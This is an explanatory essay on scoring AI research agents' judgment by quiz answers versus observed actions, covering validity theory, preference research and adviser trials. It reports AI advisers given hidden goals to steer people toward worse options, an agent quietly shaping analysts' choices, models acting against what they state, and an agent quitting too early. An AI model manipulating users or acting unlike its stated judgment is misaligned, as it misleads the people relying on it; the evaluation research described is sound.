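# Scoring an AI research agent's judgment by its answers or by its actions

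## Decision points, stated choices and continued actions

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a research project largely unaided. It reads papers, writes and runs code, looks at the results and decides what to do next, often for hours before a person sees any of its work. To judge how well it makes these decisions, an evaluator can stop it at a decision point and ask what it would do, or let it continue and watch what it does. The same agent at the same decision point can do well by one method and badly by the other.

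In a run, the model receives a task, writes a message and calls a tool, such as a shell command, a file edit or a literature search. Software around the model carries out the call and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out.

An agent can do competent engineering throughout a long run and still fail because it makes poor research decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for renting GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers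 and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The failures came from the agents' choices rather than their engineering. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

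Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is skill in deciding what to try, continue, check or drop before the outcome is known. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, treats it as using a limited budget well. An agent that proposes experiments with predictable outcomes wastes that budget even if it runs every one of them correctly. The study therefore separates proposing experiments from running them. The model under test proposes five small experiments and ranks them, and a separate agent, the executor, carries out all five, so that a model's weak coding does not count against its proposals.

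Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes much the same distinction between engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In one of the company's standard tests, Claude has to speed up a piece of training code, with the goal and the measure of success fixed in advance. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Over much the same period, the company still saw large gaps in how well Claude chose goals. A score that mixed the two skills would have risen steeply without showing whether Claude's judgment had improved.

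### Trajectories and decision points

The full record of one run is its trajectory: the messages, tool calls, results and files. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, writes it as a sequence of steps. For a single agent with fixed tools, the notation reduces to

$$\tau = (u_t, o_t, S_t, m_t)_{t=1}^{H}$$

where $u_t$ is what the agent did at step $t$, $o_t$ is what it observed, $S_t$ is the state of the files and other systems it works on, $m_t$ is its private memory and $H$ is the number of steps. Akhbari treats $\tau$ as a random variable, because the model samples its words and the tools can behave differently from one run to the next. Two runs of the same agent on the same task will usually differ, so one run shows only one of the things the agent might have done.

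Most steps in a trajectory reveal little about an agent's judgment. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, sketch an overnight run in which an agent processes more than 120 papers, runs 46 experiments and writes 166 reports. The agent narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that excluded partly correct answers, and these two choices determine how the findings should be read. Suh and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents this way, and all of them described trouble working out what an agent had decided and why.

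Human research projects also mix decisions with routine work. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, used a language model to read the code histories behind 599 machine-learning papers. About a third of the saved changes contained a research decision, meaning a change to the method, the experiments or the tests of which components matter. Much of the rest was reformatting, software updates and corrected typos.

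A decision point is a moment in a trajectory when the agent could take materially different next steps. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which looks for these moments in coding agents' work, counts two choices as reasonable only if they differ in meaning, each is defensible in advance, and neither depends on evidence that appears later. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar filter. They exclude cases where one option repeats a command that has just failed or both options describe the same approach in different words.

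In one research case that survived their filter, for example, an agent had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding, the table that turns words into numbers. The damage had raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent had just noticed that the numbers in the table were too small on average. It could retrain the table while holding the rest of the model fixed, or search for the right factor to scale the table up by. A competent engineer might have picked either. In the recorded attempts, retraining brought the loss down to 7.38, while the best rescaling reached only 10.15.

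Pan and colleagues call such a moment a "decision fork". In discussions of restored runs, "fork" instead means a copy of the run, reset to the decision point, from which a separate run can start.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a research agent has developed a new method for training a small language model. It has trained one model with the standard method, the baseline, and one with the new method, each with a single random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the training data. The new method scores two points higher on the test. The agent has budget left and can rerun both methods with more seeds, tune the new method further, or start writing up the result.

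Two points on one seed is weak evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same configuration three times and changed nothing but the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. They also give the usual formula for the number of seeds that each method needs before a comparison can reliably detect a difference $\Delta$:

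$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma = 4.4$ and $\Delta = 2$, each method needs about 102 seeds. This estimate of $\sigma$ is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and other training setups may vary much less between seeds. Still, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says that a two-point accuracy gain on one seed is not defensible, whereas a measured speedup can be if it holds over repeated batches. The test can also add noise. On a 30-question mathematics exam of the kind that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines, one extra correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

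The good choice in the invented case is to rerun. Even a few extra seeds would show how much the scores vary, and might make the gain disappear before the agent does more work on it. Tuning is a reasonable option if the agent can't run a hundred seeds, because a larger gain would be easier to confirm. By the same formula, a difference of 6.3 points needs only about 11 seeds per method. But an agent that tunes against a single seed may just be fitting that seed's noise. Writing up the result is the hardest choice to defend, since it presents an unchecked number as a finding.

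Real agents do sometimes stop searching too early. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, set a GPT-5.5 agent to improve the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. Left to itself, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. In one run it tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, and a separate monitoring program had to make it continue.

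### Asking on one fork, watching on another

Suppose that the evaluator saves the invented run just as the two-point result comes in, and restores two forks with the same messages, files and remaining budget. (Restoring a run faithfully, and doing it often enough to see how much the choices vary, is a job in itself.)

On one fork, the evaluator gives the agent a quiz, a question at a decision point about what to do next. The agent replies that it would rerun both methods with more seeds. The evaluator records this reply as the agent's stated choice and closes the fork.

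On the other fork, the evaluator adds nothing. The agent reads the same result, opens a new file and starts drafting the results section. Writing up the result is its continued choice, meaning the step it takes when nobody questions it.

The evaluator needs two forks because, on a single fork, the question and the agent's reply would stay in the text that the agent reads next. An agent that had just named the rerun might then carry it out only because it had said so, and the evaluator would not know what it would have done without the question.

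A quiz can give the agent an option set, which is a list of next steps to pick from (rerun, tune or write up), or it can ask an open question about what the agent would do next. With an option set, the agent only has to recognize that the rerun is the best of the three. An open question tests whether the agent thinks of the rerun at all, which makes it closer to the undisturbed run, where the agent gets no list either. Open answers are harder to mark, because a person or another model has to read and judge them, while a program can mark a pick from a list.

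Pan and colleagues freeze a trajectory at the decision point, hide everything after it and have a model choose between two short descriptions of what to do next. Anthropic's researchers asked an open question instead. They found 129 moments in real work sessions when a human researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work before the detour, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The moments were picked because the human had chosen poorly, so these figures do not show that either model has better judgment than the human researchers.

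The tested models mostly answered questions about somebody else's project. Anthropic's sessions belonged to human researchers working with Claude, and Pan and colleagues took their research trajectories from older agents. Their software-engineering questions are a partial exception because they came from runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also among the 14 models tested. A quiz on somebody else's run measures how well a model reads that situation. It can't show whether the model would have followed its own advice, because the model doesn't continue the run and so takes no action to compare with its answer.

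*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) scores the route that agents actually take through a data analysis. Its decision points come in matched pairs at the same place in the workflow, with data that justify going ahead in one version but not in the other. Agents took the justified route in 92% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, but in only 19% of those where they should not. Because these scores record only what agents did, they leave open whether the agents that wrongly went ahead would have recognized that they shouldn't if asked.

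The evaluator quizzes the agent on one fork and lets the other run undisturbed, which gives both a stated choice and a continued action for the same agent at the same moment. To keep the table small, the evaluator leaves out tuning and treats writing up as the bad choice.

| | Good action: the agent reruns with more seeds | Bad action: the agent starts writing up |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer:** "rerun with more seeds" | Passes on both scores | Passes the quiz, fails on the action |
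| **Bad answer:** "start writing up" | Fails the quiz, passes on the action | Fails on both scores |

Whether the evaluator collects the agent's answer or its action makes little difference when the two agree, but it determines the verdict in the two cases where they differ.

When an agent answers well but acts badly, the quiz gives it credit for judgment that its project never benefited from. That may be fair if people will use the agent as an adviser, but badly misleading if they will leave it to work alone. The same split occurs outside research. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that call an action wrong when asked as observers and then take it when placed in the situation.

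An agent that gives a bad answer but takes the right action loses marks on the quiz. The evaluator then has to work out whether the question was misleading or the agent reran the experiment out of habit, in which case it might also rerun experiments when doing so wastes money.

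## Deciding what the score must show

When a quiz and an undisturbed fork give different results, the evaluator has to decide which to trust. There are good arguments for each method and replies to all of them, and many of the replies depend on what the evaluator wants the score for.

### The case for watching

If people plan to leave an agent alone with a project, the most direct evidence is what it does when left alone with a similar one. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should study agents as behavioral scientists study people and animals, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and seeing how the behavior changes. They mainly criticize scores based only on final results, but their reasoning also counts against relying on quizzes. Nobody can work out from an agent's design everything it will do in an open-ended setting.

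An action can still be a poor guide to the judgment behind it. As Cherep and colleagues point out, two agents can reach the same result by different strategies. In their notation, a metric $M$ fails to identify a property $\phi$ if there are two agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ for which

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A record of the agent's next step can fail in this way too. In the invented case of the two-point gain, one agent might rerun the experiment because a single seed is weak evidence, and another because it reruns everything, yet both would get full marks. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change the situation, for example by supplying results from a hundred seeds, and see which agent still reruns the experiment.

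Defenders of action scores also say that an agent gives up nothing by answering. Saying "rerun with more seeds" uses none of the budget, while doing it delays the paper and uses compute that could have gone into tuning. People often recommend a prudent course and then avoid it when they have to make the sacrifices themselves. It is less clear that such sacrifices affect a language model's choices in the same way. The evaluator can also make the answer binding, so that the agent must do what it recommends.

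The argument about noticing is harder to answer. In an undisturbed run, nobody tells the agent that the two-point result calls for a decision, and it may write up the number without considering anything else. Asking the agent what it would do next tells it that a decision is due. If someone had questioned the agent that cut its exploration short in Kirgis and colleagues' study, it might have reconsidered and earned credit for a doubt it never raised by itself.

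Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking at routine moments too, so that a question no longer signals an important choice. But any question makes the agent stop and compare its options, so evaluators can't tell from the answer whether it would have stopped on its own. That matters less if a person will decide when to consult the agent.

### The case for asking

An agent's actions depend on more than its judgment. It may fail to rerun an experiment because it can't get the training job to start, has no tool for renting a second GPU, or has almost run out of money.

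A score that mixes judgment with execution can hide why a model did badly. Kanke separated the two by having separate executors run the experiments that models proposed. Experiments proposed by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound (they followed the plan and were valid) as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol. But reviewers found the evidence informative in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments, against 74% of Sol's. If each model had run its own proposals, a reader could easily have blamed this gap on Luna's coding.

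The evaluator can avoid some of this by scoring the step the agent attempts instead of the project's final result. An agent that tries to launch the rerun has shown its choice even if the job crashes. Besides, good judgment includes knowing what one can carry out, so a researcher who keeps choosing experiments they can't run is choosing badly.

Quizzes are also far cheaper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, each run had a model budget of $3,000. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave each of 20 models about 2,500 two-way choices, and the model calls for the whole study cost around $800. A quiz about research would cost more per question, because the model must first read a long trajectory, but an evaluator could still cover many more decision points than with full runs. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes the same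 tradeoff in educational testing, where long, realistic tasks leave little time to cover the rest of the subject.

More questions reduce random error, but they do nothing about a systematic difference between what the agent says and what it does. Suppose the evaluator uses a quiz to estimate how often an agent will take the better step when left alone. Over $n$ independent decision points, the expected squared error is

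$$E = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the agent's rate of good answers and $b$ is the difference between that rate and its rate of good actions. Say it gives good answers 80% of the time but takes good actions only 60% of the time. With 400 quizzes, $E$ is about 0.040, nearly all of it from $b$. Watching just six undisturbed forks would give an equally accurate estimate. If the difference were only 5 points, the evaluator would need about 78 forks to match the 400 quizzes. And if it were the same for every agent, it would not affect their ranking at all. So the case for cheap quizzes depends on how large and how constant the difference is, which the evaluator can find out only by collecting some of both.

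Finally, an answer can include the alternatives that the agent rejected and its reasons. This could help separate an agent that understands noise from one that reruns experiments by habit. Messick likewise counts what people say when asked to think aloud during a test as evidence about what their scores mean. But a model's explanation can be plausible without giving the real cause of its choice, as Cherep and colleagues also note, so it is safer to treat the stated reason as a hypothesis. If the agent says that one seed is too few, the evaluator can change the number of seeds and see whether the agent's choice changes.

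### Validity belongs to a claim

Specialists in educational testing have argued over similar problems for decades. They use the term construct validity for how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of an underlying quality, or construct, such as mathematical ability. In 1995, Messick held that validity belongs to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. On this view, no one can say whether the quiz or the action is the valid measure until the evaluator says what the score is supposed to show. Some theorists prefer a simpler definition, that a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, but the evaluator still has to say what that is.

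*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turned this idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the reasoning from the score to a conclusion or decision, then gathers evidence about the assumptions that look weakest. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and that supporting an interpretation of a score does not validate every use of it. For example, convincing evidence that a quiz measures how well an agent recognizes good next steps would not by itself justify giving the agent six days and $3,000 to spend unsupervised.

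For research agents, the two claims that matter most are:

- The agent can tell which step is better.
- Left alone, it will take the better step.

Each score needs different assumptions to support each claim.

| | "It can tell which step is better" | "Left alone, it will take the better step" |
|---|---|---|
| **Good quiz score** | The wording gave no clues, and the marking was sound | The agent would also notice the decision unprompted and act on its answer |
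| **Good action score** | The agent chose the step for its merits, not out of habit | The test projects resemble the real ones, and the agent behaves the same way in both |

Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong, and both occur here. A test can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, which he calls construct underrepresentation. A quiz has this flaw when its score is used to claim what the agent will do, because it doesn't test whether the agent notices a problem in the first place. A test can also measure something irrelevant. For example, clues in the answer options can make a quiz too easy, and broken tools can make an action score understate what the agent knows.

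What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. In Messick's example, difficult wording distorts a test of subject knowledge because poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. But if the test is meant to predict performance in work that also requires reading, reading skill belongs in the score. Similarly, a research agent's coding skill distorts a measure of whether the agent can tell which step is better, but it helps predict what the agent will get done alone.

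Evaluators often don't decide what a score must show. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), researchers have treated automatic scores, verdicts from model judges and checks of an agent's record as interchangeable measures of a single "success". But an agent can complete a task while breaking the rules it was given, so it may pass on one measure and fail on another even when both are accurate.

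### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. The claim that an agent can tell which step is better is about a capability, while the claim that it will take that step when left alone is about a propensity.

The two need different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. More capability should never hurt, so the standard model makes the chance of success rise steadily with it:

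$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For that case they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

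Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

A research agent's tendency to check its results fits this second formula. An agent that checks too little writes up noise, while one that checks too much spends its budget on reruns and never finishes. Taking the better step is always right, but any habit that leads to it can be overdone. If an action score included only decision points where checking is needed, an agent that always reruns would appear to have good judgment. The score should therefore also include points where checking is wasteful, much like the matched pairs in *DMAIC-Bench*.

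Propensities can also shift with instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task, to push models toward or away from traits such as risk aversion. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. An action score therefore describes an agent under particular instructions, and an evaluator who changes them should measure again.

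Cognitive scientists make a related distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965, between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with a student who passes a test by cheating, which is performance without competence, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety.

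Quiz answers and actions are both performances, so neither measures competence directly. An agent may answer badly because the quiz's format confused it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't reply in the form a test requires but still shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A good answer is evidence that the agent can tell which step is better, but a bad answer is weaker evidence that it can't, especially if the evaluator has tried only one wording.

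### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have long had a version of this dispute, over stated preferences (what people say they would choose) and revealed preferences (what their choices imply). In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

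People's choices can differ from what they would want on reflection, which is one reason for caution. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make this more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that play out over time. A worker who never changes a default savings rate may not have decided that it is the right one. Similarly, a research agent may start writing up because its instructions ask for a paper and drafting comes next. Beshears and colleagues still count self-reports among six kinds of evidence about what people want.

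Research on language models has borrowed these terms, though often without observing any real choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) first asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then asked whether a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians should swerve into someone else, and counted the answer as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the car is hypothetical too, so the model faces no consequences in either case.

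*AI Revealed Preferences*, published in August 2026, makes models do the work they choose. In each trial, a model gets two options, names one on the first line of its reply and then carries it out. In one experiment the options are a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. In another they are two questions to answer, and in a third, two pieces of professional work. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The models were not told about the cutoff, so they chose as if they would have to continue.

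Many of the models avoided tedious work. When dull and creative tasks called for the same amount of output, the models chose the shorter version more often for dull tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in models with greater general capability. If this carries over to research, an agent might recommend rerunning an experiment with many seeds but then do something less repetitive instead. But all three experiments required the models to do the work, so they can't show how much that requirement changed the choices.

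An evaluator could make a research quiz binding in the same way. That would meet the objection that answers have no consequences, but not the objection about whether a model would notice the choice unprompted, since the models still received a question and two options. Wang and colleagues also argue that their results are fairly safe from models that suspect a test, partly because it is rarely obvious which task a model is supposed to prefer. A research quiz lacks that protection because most capable models will guess that the examiner wants to hear "collect more evidence".

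The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in described dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Forcing an answer can therefore make an agent look inconsistent when it has no firm view.

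The analogy fails at one important point, because a preference can't be mistaken in the way a judgment can. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* uses the example of Yolanda, who prefers blueberries to strawberries. That preference isn't irrational by itself. We can only ask that her preferences be consistent, so that if she prefers cherries to blueberries, she also prefers cherries to strawberries.

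A research agent that prefers writing up a result to rerunning the experiment can be wrong even if its preferences are consistent. Its answer and its action may agree because it misjudges the evidence both times, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right. When a person's stated and revealed preferences differ, economists have to ask which one reflects what the person wants. An evaluator can instead ask which step was better for the project, given what the agent knew and the resources it had.

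### A predictive test

The evaluator can test the scores by how well they forecast results. The first step is to collect both scores for each agent at the same decision points, as in the invented example. Each agent then works undisturbed on new projects, and graders who have not seen either score judge the results. A simple model for the comparison is

$$R_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_C C_i + \beta_Q Q_i + \beta_A A_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

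where $R_{ij}$ is the result of agent $i$ on new project $j$, $\mu_j$ allows for how hard the project is, $C_i$ is a separate measure of engineering skill, $Q_i$ is the quiz score, $A_i$ is the action score and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The evaluator fits the model with engineering skill and the quiz score, then with engineering skill and the action score, and then with all three. Engineering skill has to be there because strong models tend to do well at everything, so either score could forecast results without measuring judgment at all.

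The comparison shows which score forecasts better and whether adding the other reduces the error. If the quiz alone forecasts as well as both scores together, the evaluator can skip the continuations. If adding the quiz to the action score doesn't improve the forecast, a high quiz score doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a program to predict, from labels for the capabilities each question required, whether a model would answer it correctly. They then added labels for the propensities each question called for. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On questions from benchmarks used in training, the extra labels raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks left out of training,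 they raised it by 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models. A test limited to the training benchmarks would have missed this small improvement.

The score must also predict something other than more answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes by how seven models chose between them. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. But Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use the preferred outcomes to motivate better work, as Wang and colleagues report. A quiz can likewise give very consistent scores that poorly predict how an agent's projects will turn out.

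*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) forecasts the outcomes of economic games from models' answers alone, then compares them with the outcomes of the models' actual choices. The comparison uses only the last round, where players have no later moves to plan for. The forecasts were most consistently wrong about how much money the models earned for themselves. Research decisions can rarely be isolated from later ones in this way, because the value of a rerun depends on what the agent does with the result.

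For research agents, Kanke comes closest to the full test. Each agent ranked its five experiments and, before any had run, forecast their outcomes. The agents' first choices matched the experiment auditors valued most, more often than random picks would have. But the study did not show that this was any better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were also not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that was given only the original paper and the five plans. A new score should have to beat simple alternatives like these. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so their rankings had no consequences, and the study cannot compare those rankings with choices about which experiments to continue.

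The full test, with twelve agents on ten new projects at $3,000 a run, would cost $360,000, and twelve agents is still a small sample. If their scores and average results had a 0.5 correlation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.83. Small experiments like Kanke's, each limited to 45 minutes on one GPU, would make more data affordable, but they would provide less evidence about decisions that matter only over several days.

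The results also have to match the claim. If the agent will work alone, the evaluator should forecast how the agent's own projects turn out. If it will only give advice, the relevant results come from projects where someone else carries out its recommendations.

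## Uses in which a good plan counts even if the agent does not carry it out

Research agents often don't decide what a project does next. Kanke reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined agents inside four frontier labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A person may ask an agent for a recommendation and then decide, or a program may prompt it to choose between several experiments and then run the one it picks. In these cases, an agent can be useful even if it would not have followed its own advice, because the person or program follows it instead.

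### Advice to people

People use an adviser for its recommendations, so its score should come from the choices it states. How much those choices matter depends on how often people adopt them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. The company's researchers tested this assumption in a randomized trial, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).

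Fifty analysts who work on causal inference, the use of data to estimate what caused what, spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

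- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms, or on the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each choice and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

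Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a choice an analyst had already made, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, moving recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069, above the usual 5% threshold). But the earlier choices had already shaped many of the recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article in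 the Chinese technology press, explains that the choices mattered this much because each could move the estimated gain by several points, while the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%.

An agent's stated judgment can therefore determine the direction of a project that a person officially runs, sometimes without the person noticing. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

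The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used one task with synthetic data, and recruited analysts who knew the methods but not the subject. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also wrote code, so some analysts may have followed its advice because that was less work. Still, agents have leanings even when no one tells them to take sides. In a separate check without an assigned position, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, the choices they share because of its habits could look like independent agreement.

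None of this shows that the agent gave good advice. A coin chose its positions, and both options were defensible, so the 86% measures influence and says nothing about judgment. A simple model shows why an evaluator needs to know both. Suppose that a person working alone takes the better of two steps with probability $u$, and that the agent recommends it with probability $q$. The person adopts the agent's recommendation with probability $f$ and otherwise decides alone. The chance of a good decision is then

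$$P(\text{good}) = fq + (1-f)u$$

The trial's 72-point effect corresponds to $f = 0.72$. The 86% is higher because people who ignore a coin flip still agree with it half the time. If a person would choose well 70% of the time alone, an agent that is right 80% of the time raises this to about 77%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to about 63%. The true $f$ is probably lower when one option is clearly worse, since people then have a reason to object.

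Users don't always object to bad advice, though. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden goal of steering people toward a worse option in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in the financial scenarios, preferences moved toward the bad options by up to 38 points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful. Buying a fitness tracker is very different from designing an experiment, but the result is a good reason not to score an adviser by user satisfaction.

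Anthropic's trial also compared analysts who used the agent with 11 who worked without it. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But the 11 analysts had chosen to work without it, and the others had help with coding as well as with decisions, so the comparison can't show how much the advice contributed.

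People also differ in how they use an agent's output. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals complete a data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more work completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left part of the task undone so they could check the agent's output. In Anthropic's trial, though, experience did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence. The findings are compatible because expertise helps people find mistakes, and the trial's options contained none.

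An evaluator who scores an adviser should therefore grade its recommendations at decision points like those its users will face. When two options are equally defensible, the agent should get credit for saying so and giving the case for each, which the agent in the trial rarely did, and not for picking either one. The evaluator should also consider the advice the agent volunteers. On 77% of the trial's decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, so a score based only on direct questions would miss much of the advice users receive.

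Users also ask questions in ways that suggest an answer. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 analyzed whether an exposure affected the rate of a disease, with the task framed either to fit the model's existing beliefs or to oppose them. How often it reached a given conclusion differed by 88 points between the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when the prompt also identified the variables measured after the exposure, which can distort that estimate. An adviser that recommends the right step under one framing may not do so under another, so the evaluator should try several.

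The most convincing supplement would be a second trial. The evaluator would randomly assign people to receive advice from one agent, another agent or no agent. Graders would then judge the finished projects without knowing who had received which advice.

### Choosing which candidate to run

In some research systems, a program rather than a person acts on the model's answer. A coding model can write many versions of an experiment in the time it takes to run one, so the system has to choose which version to run on the GPU. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make this choice in *AI Research Preference Models*.

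They added it to AIRA-dojo, an agent that searches for good solutions to machine-learning tasks. The agent keeps a tree of the solutions it has tried, each with a validation score, meaning its result on data that it did not train on. One round of the search works like this:

1. The agent takes the solution with the highest validation score so far as its starting point.
2. A language model writes 15 modified versions of that solution, each with a plan and code, but runs none of them.
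3. The preference model compares the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament. It sees both plans, both programs and the scores of earlier solutions, and names the version with more long-term promise.
4. The agent runs only the winner, records its score and adds it to the tree.

Foster and colleagues ask language models to compare solutions because they found the models unreliable at predicting the score a solution would get. They also ask the models to consider long-term promise, so that a good idea with an easily fixed bug can beat a working program with little potential.

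The software runs whichever experiment the preference model picks, so the model can't recommend one experiment and carry out another. The program also prompts the model for a choice in every round, so the model doesn't have to notice that a decision is due. Two of the main objections to quizzes therefore don't apply here.

One version of the preference model only reads the candidates. A second version first runs small pilot experiments for up to five minutes, often on part of the data or with shorter training. Foster and colleagues tell this version it has 45 minutes because it otherwise tends to stop too soon. They tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each run. Scores range from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best published result.

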